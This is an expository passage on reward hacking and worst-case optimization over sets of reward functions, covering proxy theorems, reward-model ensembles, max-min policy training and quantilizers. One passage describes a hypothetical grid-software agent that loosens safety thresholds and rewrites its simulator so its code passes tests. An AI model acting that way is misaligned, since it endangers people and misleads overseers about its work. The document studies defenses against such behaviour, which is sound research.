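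| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its highest | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system improves things at first, and true utility reaches its maximum at the second stage. Every later gain in the proxy takes resources from diversity and well-being. Someone who checked the results at the second stage would have excellent evidence that the proxy worked.

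The theorem also confirms Neth's warning about sets of proxies that share an omission. Suppose V contains many weightings of ad revenue and engagement. The lowest score over V still rises with those two attributes and doesn't depend on the others, so it is also a proxy that the theorem covers. The max-min rule therefore drives diversity and well-being to zero as well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that true utility will end up below any chosen level if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The result requires a condition called compactness, which means roughly that no attribute can keep rising or falling forever without either exhausting the resources or taking utility below a given level.

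Neth argues that compactness is too weak to show whether optimizing a proxy leaves people worse off than they were. Suppose two goods, x and y, must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither can be negative. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy gives x of about 4.25 and y of 0. If people start with 3 of each good, true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if they start with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. The set of allowed pairs is compact in both cases.

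The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every value function that has a lowest possible value. A proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute the proxy omits is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. The theorem then implies that a system that settles on the best state for the proxy leaves people worse off than today. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale of value. Like the original theorem, this result describes where optimization ends but not how soon the harm begins.

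One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption that more of every attribute is better, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. Another noted that one proposed remedy, in which people keep changing the proxy to track the attributes that matter most at the time, requires knowing the true utility function. A second remedy, holding the unmentioned attributes constant, could have strange effects. If the proxy didn't mention a tree's height, the system would have to keep cutting the tree as it grew.

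A search can also exploit the boundary when the value function includes every attribute. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* describes a restaurant system trained to optimize both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Its value function can rise with both and still be highest where the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. Cross and colleagues prove that the maximum can fall at any point on the frontier, where one attribute can improve only if another gets worse.

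But a set of value functions can protect against this error. Suppose the squares of meals and satisfaction add up to at most 100, and V contains every weighted average that gives meals a weight between 0.2 and 0.8. Serving meals alone scores only 2 when meals have a weight of 0.2, while equal amounts of both score about 7.1 under every weighting, so the max-min rule chooses equal amounts. The rule protects against wrong weights on the attributes V includes, but not against an attribute that every function in V omits.

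### Unlimited positions and blind directions

A correct linear formula may still give no useful limit, because the bound grows with the length of x. Suppose every member of an investor's set U implies that an asset will return at least 1% more than the cost of borrowing, but it actually returns 1% less. On a position of 100 euros, the investor expects to gain at least 1 euro and loses 1 euro. If the investor can borrow without limit, the max-min problem has no finite solution, since doubling the position always doubles the gain that U guarantees, and the true loss has no limit either. Even a finite x can be large enough to make tiny errors ruinous, as in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's antenna.

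Even when position sizes are limited, an uncertainty set can be too narrow in the direction that a search favors. Portfolio managers call one version of this the factor alignment problem.

Managers who choose stocks by computer often combine an alpha model, which predicts which stocks will do well, with a risk model. The risk model estimates how stock prices move together, using a limited number of common factors such as industry, growth and recent price momentum. It can also define an ellipsoidal uncertainty set U for returns. A portfolio's worst return over U is then its expected return minus a fixed multiple of its predicted standard deviation. When the risk model lacks a factor, U is too thin in that factor's direction.

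*Factor Alignment Problems and Quantitative Portfolio Management* (Ceria, Saxena and Stubbs, 2012) attributes some mismatches to differences in how the alpha model and the risk model define the same quantity. Both may compare a company's book value with its share price, for example, but adjust the accounts in different ways. In *An Empirical Case Study of Factor Alignment Problems Using the USER Model* (Saxena and Stubbs, 2012), the risk model's value factor also used this ratio, but the part of the alpha model's version that the risk model could not explain was a statistically significant source of common movements in half of the periods studied.

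An optimizer treats this unexplained part as extra return with no common risk. Saxena and Stubbs (2010), in *Finance, Statistics, Accounting, Optimization and some Alignment Problems*, prove that an unconstrained optimizer always gives it a larger share of the portfolio than it had in the forecast. In their example, three quarters of a manager's forecast is growth, a factor in the risk model, and one quarter is a signal unrelated to any of the model's factors. The manager wants a portfolio tilted mainly toward growth.

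The optimizer sets each holding in proportion to its predicted return divided by its predicted variance. *Augmented Risk Models to Mitigate Factor Alignment Problems* (Saxena and Stubbs, 2015) describes a risk model in which the common factors had 30 to 50 times the variance of a single company's own movements. If the company-specific variance is 1 and the common variance is 30, growth gets 0.75/31, or 0.024, and the other signal gets 0.25/1, or 0.25. The portfolio tilts about ten times as strongly toward the signal as toward growth. If the signal had as much common risk as growth, the correct holdings would be three to one in favor of growth.

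The 2010 paper tested 25 strategies based on the forecasts of real portfolio managers. It measured misalignment as the share of a forecast, or of a portfolio, that the risk factors did not explain. With one type of risk model, this share was on average 43% higher in the optimized portfolios than in the forecasts, and with another it was 26% higher. The unexplained part was also risky, with returns that varied about as much as those of an average factor in the risk model.

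The 2015 paper simulated a monthly strategy for US stocks from 1999 to 2009. The optimizer kept predicted active risk, the standard deviation of the portfolio's return relative to the market index, at 3.0%, but the realized risk was 3.81%. The same risk model's predictions were unbiased for randomly chosen portfolios, so a manager who tested it on those would have found nothing wrong. With an ellipsoid of radius 3, the guaranteed return would have been 9 percentage points below the expected return. Based on the realized risk, the gap should have been 11.4 points.

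Ordinary portfolio rules can add to the problem. A cap on each holding, for example, pushes the optimizer toward combinations that match no factor in the risk model. *Constraints in Quantitative Strategies* (Handley, 2014) summarizes a study in which standard constraints led managers to underestimate active risk by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. The asset manager SEI (2026) still described the mismatch as a particular problem for factor-based strategies.

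Misalignment is sometimes harmless. When the computer maker Dell restated its earnings, an alpha modeler might have changed the forecast for Dell while the risk model stayed the same. The unexplained part of the forecast would then concern only Dell and carry little common risk.

Michaud's "error maximization" comes from noisy estimates and shrinks as data accumulate, but more data will not add a missing factor to a risk model. Saxena and Stubbs instead recommend adding one factor, made of the part of the forecast that the existing factors do not explain, and estimating its variance from past returns. In their mathematical model, this removes the bias in predicted risk and improves the portfolio. The remedy depends on past market prices, which show how any combination of stocks would have performed, even if nobody held it. A designer has no such record for an option like E, which people have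 never judged.

### When are sets of value functions safe?

Errors in a value function do little harm if the system has only a few options, because it cannot choose a misjudged option outside them. If there are 200 options and people check all of them equally often, each has probability 1/200, so an average error of 0.01 allows an error of at most 2 on any one option. With a million options, the same average allows an error of 10,000. One of the NeurIPS reviewers rejected Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's premise, arguing that engineers design AI systems for specific tasks and test their objectives on those tasks. This is a good argument about systems with few options, but it is much weaker for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

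Smoothness can limit errors on options that nobody has checked. Suppose that v* and every member of V change by at most L points for each unit of distance between options, and that every member is within ε of v* at the checked options. Consider an unchecked option at a distance d from the nearest checked one. Between the two, v* can change by at most Ld, and so can a member of V, so the member's error at the unchecked option is at most

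ε + 2Ld.

With ε = 0.1, L = 2 and d = 0.5, the limit is 2.1 for every option within distance d, including those with probability zero under the reference distribution.

The number of checks needed to cover a set of options grows rapidly with the number of features. If one feature ranges from 0 to 10, ten evenly spaced checks put every option within 0.5 of a checked one. If distance means the largest difference in any feature, three such features require 1,000 checks and 20 require 10²⁰.

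The designer also needs a measure of distance that fits what people care about. At the railway junction, moving a single switch can turn a delay into a crash. Two programs can differ by one character when only one deletes the user's files. Learned reward models seldom come with a known limit on how fast true value can change with distance.

The safest case is one where the formula is known. If people's values really are a weighted sum of attributes that the designer can list and measure, the unknown weights are parameters, and the linear bound applies to them as it does to fuel costs.

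### Rich sets and structured sets

When the designer has neither a known formula nor a full set of checks, how the max-min rule treats unfamiliar options depends on what V contains. A rich set contains many functions that disagree about those options, whereas a structured set allows only functions of a certain form, which extend the known scores to new options in similar ways.

Suppose the designer of the railway system has the faulty value function and knows that it is wrong about at most one setting. A rich set would contain every function that differs from it on at most one setting. This set contains v*, so the guarantee holds. But for each of the four settings, some function in the set gives a score of 0, so all four have a lowest score of 0 and the max-min rule ranks a crash equal to a clear track. Minimax regret does worse on this set. It selects the crash, which has a largest regret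 of 0.9, compared with 1 for every other setting.

Smoothness makes a rich set more useful, but not by much. Let V contain every function that matches the scores of the tested options exactly and changes by at most L points per unit of distance. If tested option i has score yᵢ and lies at a distance dᵢ from x, the lowest score that any member gives x is the largest of the numbers

yᵢ − L × dᵢ.

The worst-case score of a tested option is its known score. For an untested option, it is lower than the best tested score by at least L times the distance to the nearest tested option. The max-min rule therefore always chooses the best option people have already tested. The guarantee is sound, but the system's search contributes nothing new.

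In the earlier example of answer lengths, an answer of x pages is worth x − x²/10. People have tested answers of up to one page, but the system can write up to 20 pages. The best answer has five pages and is worth 2.5. Each of the following sets fits the tested answers to within 0.1.

| Functions in V | Pages chosen | Guaranteed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines through zero with slopes from 0.9 to 1 | 20 | 18 | −20 |
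| All functions that match the tests exactly and have slopes between −3 and 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Curves x − bx² with b between 0 and 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.875 |

The straight lines are a structured set, but the structure is wrong, and their predictions are most confident where the error is largest. The second set contains the true function, but it never allows an answer longer than the ones people have tested. The set of curves does best because it also contains the true function and still lets the system improve on the tested answers. But to choose this set, the designer has to know that long answers eventually get worse, and roughly how quickly. The tested answers don't show this, because the straight lines fit them to within the same margin.

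Neth describes a related dilemma for single utility functions. A broad function, sensitive to everything that matters, is too complicated to write down, while a narrow one can be written down but fails under optimization. With an admissible set, the designer doesn't have to find the one correct broad function, but still has to describe a collection that includes it and excludes enough other functions to be useful.

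In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who passes on a certain number of bits of information about the true reward. A capable agent that knows its environment then maximizes a proxy based on those bits. They assume that the present state of the world is worth far more than almost any other outcome the agent might bring about. An agent that optimizes a goal unrelated to people's values will therefore probably destroy most of that value, whereas simple or random behavior leaves the world much as it was. They prove that, under these conditions, a safe proxy has to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward.

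Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds, and it rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could correct either fault once they noticed it, but they could not list all such faults in advance. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign and usually easy to fix, but their theorem concerns agents capable enough to find extreme strategies.

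This result also applies to a set of reward functions V if a designer gives each outcome the lowest score that any member of V gives it. Those lowest scores form a single fixed reward function, which must contain as much information about people's values as any other safe proxy.

Suppose a system's plans can have 300 side effects, and the designer doesn't know which are good. A rich set contains all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of plus and minus signs, and each yes-or-no answer from people settles one sign. After 100 answers, the max-min rule uses the 100 settled signs but counts each of the other 200 effects as harmful in whichever direction a plan moves it. It will reject a plan worth 10 points on the settled effects if the unsettled ones could subtract more than 10, so a plan that changes many things at once is unlikely to pass. The designer could instead assume that the other 200 effects resemble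 the 100 that people have judged. If those 100 were all good, every member of V would give a plan a higher score for producing more of the other 200, including any that are harmful.

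## What happened when learned reward functions were optimized in the worst case?

Researchers began testing worst-case rules on ensembles of learned reward models in 2023. None of the tests could check containment, because nobody can write down people's true value function. Most tests on language models used a larger model as a substitute for people's judgment, and measured whether training against smaller reward models produced answers that also scored well on the larger one.

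### Five small reward models and one large one

Coste and colleagues replaced v* with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a method Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had introduced to study overoptimization without paying human judges. They used the large model to compare pairs of answers to instructions, then trained five small reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each, on the comparisons. Because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, Coste and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with 25% of the comparisons reversed.

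Coste and colleagues combined the five scores for each answer in three ways: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. They also compared two kinds of search. One was reinforcement learning over 3,000 training steps, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest combined score is selected.

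True reward never declined when best-of-n sampling used the minimum or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 answers per question. It declined with the average when a quarter of the judgments were wrong. All three rules beat the typical single reward model, by about 30% with clean judgments and up to 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it on their own, and eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

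They argue that the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. The experiment does not measure how often this holds for human values. The large reward model was also a language model trained on human preferences, so the experiment counted any mistake it shared with the small ones as a success.

### Errors that every member made

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source. They trained reward models on real human preferences for two of the tasks, and examined what the trained language models wrote.

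They wanted to know how much the members of an ensemble have to differ. At each of three sizes, they trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds. They then made five reward models from each version, again with different seeds, which gave 25 per task and size.

These reward models performed almost identically on data similar to their training data. The largest ones predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. But when two reward models built from different versions of T5 each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task.

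This diversity helped. With best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by an ensemble built from five versions of T5 beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble built from a single version and 85.3% for the average single reward model. These ensembles averaged their members' scores. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other rules, although the cautious rules did slightly better on the Reddit task when the reward models were small.

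Taking the minimum over reward models also requires their scores to share a common scale, as with the moral views in the health service example. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a model's scores for answers to the same question. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores for that question would therefore leave its preferences unchanged but could change which answer has the highest minimum score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

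Reinforcement learning then revealed errors that the ensembles could not correct:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the human data were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training on the ensemble, about half the answers were lists.
- People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries. Training doubled the length of the summaries, and also doubled the amount of text they had in common with the original post.
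- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

These ensembles used the average of their members' scores. Using the minimum would probably not have done better on length or missing numbers, because training on any single member pushed the summaries the same way, and if every member's score rises with length, so does the lowest score. The effect on lists is less clear, because training on a single member produced them about half the time for only three of the five members.

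Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to how ensembles extrapolate. The members tend to disagree about close calls, but far from the training data they can all extend the same trend. In the earlier example of answer lengths, every straight line that fit the one-page answers also overrated the 20-page answer.

The amount of overoptimization the researchers measured depended on the judge. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. When the researchers replaced it with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which language models had lower quality if reinforcement learning had moved them further from the original.

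### Every reward that correlates with a proxy

Five reward models are a very small admissible set. Liu and colleagues use the infinite set described earlier, in which every reward function has a chosen correlation r with a proxy. The correlation condition comes from Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, who say reward hacking occurs when optimizing a correlated proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

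P is the proxy, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. V contains every reward function R with the same mean and standard deviation whose correlation with P is r. E is a new policy's average proxy reward. χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the reference policy's. It is the variance, under the reference policy, of the share of time the new policy spends in each situation divided by the reference policy's share.

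Liu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is in V, and the new policy goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, then the improvement in true reward is at least

rE − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²).

In geometric terms, the proof splits any reward in V into rP + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The first part contributes rE to the new policy's reward, and Nature chooses Z to do as much harm as possible. The ratio has variance χ², of which the proxy accounts for E². Because Z is uncorrelated with the proxy, only the remaining χ² − E² can affect Z's average under the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average can be no lower than −√(χ² − E²).

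For example, suppose a reference policy divides its time equally between three situations, and a new policy spends all its time in the one with the highest proxy reward.

| Situation | Reference policy's share | New policy's share | Proxy reward | Worst reward in V if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.52 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.40 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | −1.37 | −0.88 |

Here E = 1. The ratios are 3, 0 and 0, so χ² = 2, and the bound is 0.4 − √0.84 × √(2 − 1), or about −0.52. The policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation, but the true reward could fall by about half of one. If r were 0.8, the same policy would improve the true reward by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

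The max-min policy for r = 0.4 spends 58% of its time in A, 42% in B and none in C. It changes the time shares exactly in proportion to the proxy rewards, so χ² equals E² and Nature has nothing to exploit. The guaranteed improvement is 0.29.

The condition about where the new policy goes is essential because a correlation under the reference policy doesn't constrain rewards in situations that policy never encounters. V therefore contains rewards that are arbitrarily low in those situations, and a policy that spends any time in them has no guarantee. The guarantee is also very weak if the new policy spends its time in situations the reference policy rarely encounters. If it spent all its time in a situation that the reference policy encounters once in a million steps, and E were still 1, the bound would be about −916.

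V is therefore a rich set, as defined in the previous section. Its members disagree so much about unfamiliar situations that the max-min rule avoids those situations, whereas the rule chose option E because every member of V overrated it. The designer still has to choose r. If the proxy reward E is positive, setting r below the true correlation weakens the guarantee but leaves it valid, while setting r above the true correlation can make the guarantee false.

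Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan had proposed a simpler method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). It maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, which in the units used here is

E − √(1 − r²) × √χ².

Dividing the max-min objective by the correlation r puts the two methods on the same scale. The max-min penalty then has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which is 2.29 at r = 0.4, compared with 0.92 for ORPO. As r approaches zero, the max-min weight grows without limit, while ORPO's approaches 1. The max-min penalty also does not apply to changes in behavior that match the proxy.

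### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in five environments, each with a flawed proxy:

- In Traffic, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The true reward counts commute time, but the proxy counts speed instead.
- In Pandemic, the system sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In Glucose, the system gives insulin to a simulated diabetic. The proxy measures the patient's expected costs, and the true reward measures health risk.
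- In Tomato, an agent waters plants on a grid, and the proxy pays a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

The following table gives each result relative to the reference policy, which scores 0, in standard deviations of reward under that policy. The worst-case columns leave out situations the reference policy never encounters.

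| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every environment, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. It also prevented reward hacking in Pandemic, where ORPO ended below the reference policy. In three environments, ORPO achieved a higher true reward, but its designers had used the true reward to tune its penalty, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

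All the worst-case scores are negative, although copying the reference policy would guarantee a score of 0. By these estimates, the max-min policies therefore did not solve the max-min problem, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of them improves on the reference policy. True reward did improve, but this was because the proxies are better than the worst member of V.

In the language task, Liu and colleagues also tested an ensemble that averaged five small reward models. On the 8-billion-parameter model's scale, training on the ensemble raised the score by 0.15 points over the reference policy, compared with 0.35 for max-min training and 0.54 for ORPO, even though the ensemble had the highest proxy score of the three. This is evidence against averaging similar reward models, but the experiment didn't include training on the minimum of their scores.

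The results depended heavily on r, which nobody knew in advance. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies in every environment with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and published full results for every environment except the language task. In 13 of the 36 combinations of r and the four remaining environments, the max-min policy earned a higher true reward than the reference policy. In Tomato, the reference policy scores 5.96 on the original scale, while the max-min policy's true reward was 6.65 at r = 0.6 and 0.16 at r = 0.7.

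A low r did not guarantee safety in practice either. In Pandemic and Glucose, every r up to 0.6 gave a worse result than the reference policy, even though a lower r should make training more cautious. Choosing the r with the best estimated worst case would have worked in all four environments. This rule doesn't need access to the true reward, but four successes are little evidence that it works in general.

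### Where the reference policy never went

In theory, both methods should avoid situations the reference policy never encounters, because visiting them makes χ² infinite. In practice, a designer has to estimate χ² from samples. In continuous environments, both methods do this by training a classifier to tell the two policies' behavior apart and converting its output into the ratio between the shares of time the policies spend in a given situation.

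Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code trained the classifier too little. In Traffic, the classifier's loss stayed at about 1.4, close to the 1.39 (2 log 2) of a classifier that always gives even odds. Even odds imply that the two policies behave identically, so the estimated χ² was close to zero and the penalty had almost no effect.

With the original code, the Traffic policy spent 3.8 of every 10,000 steps in situations that the classifier marked as new to the reference policy. Training the classifier properly reduced this to 1.8, and the max-min policies spent no steps in such situations. The improvement increased training time, from about 7 hours to 37 in Glucose. The classifier marked no situations as new for any method in Pandemic or Glucose, and Liu and colleagues suspect this may be because it could not recognize them.

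The estimated penalty is also a learned function, so a search can exploit it too. A policy gains whenever it reaches an unfamiliar situation that the classifier labels as familiar. The guarantee the designer calculates will then be wrong, even if the set V contains the true reward.

Brief time in new situations matters only if the reward there can be low enough. Liu and colleagues could count visits to such situations directly in Tomato. ORPO with a well-trained classifier spent 0.31 of every 10,000 steps in new situations and had a worst-case reward of −1.09 elsewhere. The max-min policy spent 0.10 of every 10,000 steps in new situations and had a worst-case reward of −1.37 elsewhere. The max-min policy has the better overall worst case only if the reward in a new situation can fall below about −13,500 standard deviations.

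### When a feature was missing

Liu and colleagues also tested a structured set of rewards, limited to weighted sums of features the designer knows, with no negative weights. This limit excludes many implausible rewards and lets the designer see which weights would do the most harm. They calculated the worst case in this set twice, first with the proxy's features and then with the true reward's features. The true reward's features include commute time in Traffic and political cost in Pandemic, which the training had not used.

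| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-min over all correlated rewards | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Max-min over weighted sums | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Only the policies trained on weighted sums had a calculated worst case better than the reference policy. With the true features, both worst cases were worse than the reference policy. In Traffic, the structured set fell behind the richer set, whose result did not change. In Pandemic, the structured set stayed ahead, and the worst reward put nearly all its weight on political cost and one other feature.

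This is a mild version of the failure that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, in which every member of V omits the same attribute. A designer who looked only at the proxy's features would have wrongly believed in a guarantee of 0.65. The policies still earned good true rewards, 16.5 in Traffic and 3.7 in Pandemic, because the true weights were far from the worst ones.

### Disagreement does not reveal shared error

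Afrin and Shihab prove that a designer cannot detect shared errors from the scores alone. If the true value of each answer were higher by some amount h, which can differ between answers, and every judge's error on that answer were lower by the same h, all the scores would stay the same.

For example, Option E would get the same three scores of 9 whether its true value were 9 or −50, and adding judges with the same error would not help. The designer needs either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

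A shared error also limits how much averaging can help. Suppose J judges have errors of variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The error in their average has variance

s² = 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J.

If a search picks the highest average score among K answers, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overstatement is at most

√(2s² log K),

provided that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and any constant bias has been removed. The true value of the chosen answer falls short of the best available answer by at most twice this amount on average.

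For five judges with a correlation of 0.5, s² = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. They are equivalent to 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent judges.

| Answers searched | One judge | Five judges, correlation 0.5 | Any number of judges, correlation 0.5 | Five independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Making the errors independent would lower the limit far more than adding judges would. The limit also grows slowly with the number of answers searched, only doubling from 32 answers to a million.

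The theorem covers averages with fixed weights, which the minimum doesn't have, because different judges may give the lowest score to different answers. The first limit still applies to the minimum, because the lowest score is never above the average. The second limit does not, because a large underestimate by one judge can rule out an excellent answer.

### Audits of real judges

Afrin and Shihab first tested real reward models against a separate one kept out of every ensemble. The ensembles drew on three families of models, and two small language models each wrote 32 answers to each of 200 questions. Four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement of answer quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but the loss compared with the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. Because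 the study tested just one group of four, it can't separate the effect of how many reward models were used from the effect of which ones were used.

A second audit tested every combination of five judges on the school mathematics problems described earlier, where selecting by the minimum score gave 13 correct answers and selecting by the average gave 12. Using only the judge that had done best on separate data gave 9. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Every rule still failed to select a correct answer for most of the 44 problems that had one available.

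A program can check answers to mathematics problems, but open-ended questions need another standard of quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two large reward models as standards and found that their scores had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended questions and 0.42 on mathematics problems. On the open-ended questions, the measured loss from choosing with an ensemble was 4.0 points by one standard and 7.3 by the other.

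This complicates the other language model experiments, which also used a larger model as their standard. Any random errors in the standard look like an error that all the judges share, so they can make an ensemble seem worse than it is, while any mistakes the standard shares with the judges will make the ensemble seem better than it is.

Disagreement among judges might still help a designer decide what to ask people. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained some language models on questions the judges disagreed about and others on random questions. The first group scored higher in all three pairs of training runs, but the difference was too small and uncertain to show a benefit.

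### Discounting uncertain rewards

Other methods use disagreement during training to decide how far to trust a reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives the reward less weight when disagreement is high either among several estimates of an action's long-run value or among human annotators. The experiments use simulated annotators.

Singha contrasts this with conservative Q-learning, which uniformly lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. In grid worlds and simulated robot control, discounting reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, and safety violations stayed near zero with 10% to 30% noise in the annotations.

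The method assumes that the average error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two uncertainties, so the error must be small when both are low. Option E violates this assumption, and so do the doubled summaries, which every member of the ensemble rewarded. Singha also proves that the discounted learning process converges to a single solution. This is useful for training, but the process would converge just as reliably if the annotators and the value estimates all shared the same error.

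### How hard did these experiments search?

The largest best-of-n search in these studies, at 12,500 answers per question, took about 700 hours on a data-center processor for 1,000 questions. Suppose that for each question, one answer in a million is a disaster that all five reward models score above everything else. A search of 12,500 answers would find such an answer for about 1.2% of the questions. Unless its true reward were extremely low, the average true reward would hardly change, and a graph of the results would show no overoptimization. A search of a million answers would find one for about 63% of the questions.

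The √(log K) limit can't be used to predict what happens in a larger search either, because it assumes that the errors keep the same light tails however many answers the search covers. A one-in-a-million error this large would violate that assumption. Afrin and Shihab extend the limit to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given the search's full history. They exclude training in which the language model and the judges keep changing together.

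Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common. In both 2023 studies, it caused overoptimization that the same ensembles had avoided or limited under best-of-n sampling. However, the language models were small. Coste and colleagues trained one with 1.4 billion parameters, and in four of Liu and colleagues' five environments, the policy was a neural network with only two to four layers. Lists and long summaries are also errors that a person can easily see, but a more capable system could find overrated options that its designers would not recognize as mistakes.

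## How can a design be protected against its own search?

A designer who cannot find every overrated option in advance can still make the system less likely to choose one. In an earlier example, a search always returned an option that every function in V overrates by 10,000 points, although the reference distribution produces it only once in a million draws. A system that instead picked at random from the best-scoring tenth of that distribution would choose the option once in 100,000 draws and lose an average of 0.1 points to the error.

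### Sampling near the top

Jessica Taylor proposed such a system, called a quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem using the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

A q-quantilizer ranks options by a proxy score s and samples from the top fraction q of a reference distribution D. With q = 1, it samples from D itself. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring option that D can produce.

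The probabilities in the top fraction add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. The new probability Q(x) of any option is therefore at most D(x)/q. Let c(x) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Then

average of c under Q ≤ (1/q) × average of c under D.

The designer does not have to know c(x), the amount by which the proxy overrates option x. If c(x) averages k under D, the average true value of the quantilizer's choice is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

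Suppose the scores under D are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and k = 0.01.

| Fraction q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.01 | 4.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.045 | 9.78 | 0.22 | 9.55 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 1 | 8.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 10 | about 0 |
| One in a million | 10 | 10,000 | −9,990 |

The guarantee is highest at q = √(k/5), or about 4.5%. If the proxy's average error were a hundred times smaller, the best q would be only ten times smaller.

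Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. The system can choose an option x only if x appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most nD(x). Picking the best of ten answers therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 10, the same bound as for a 0.1-quantilizer. For the largest search that Coste and colleagues ran, the bound is 12,500.

To use the bound, a designer needs an estimate of k. If people judged a thousand options drawn at random from D, they would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million option above, and the designer would estimate k as zero when it was really 0.01.

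### The errors a quantilizer guards against

The quantilizer is also the solution to a max-min problem in which Nature chooses the proxy's errors. Let V be the set of all value functions that never exceed s and fall short of it by at most k on average under D. The system chooses a distribution S over the options, and then Nature chooses a value function from V.

Nature does the most damage by putting the whole error on one option. It can lower that option's value by k/D(x), which costs the system k × S(x)/D(x) on average. The guaranteed value is therefore

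average score under S − k × (highest ratio of S(x) to D(x)).

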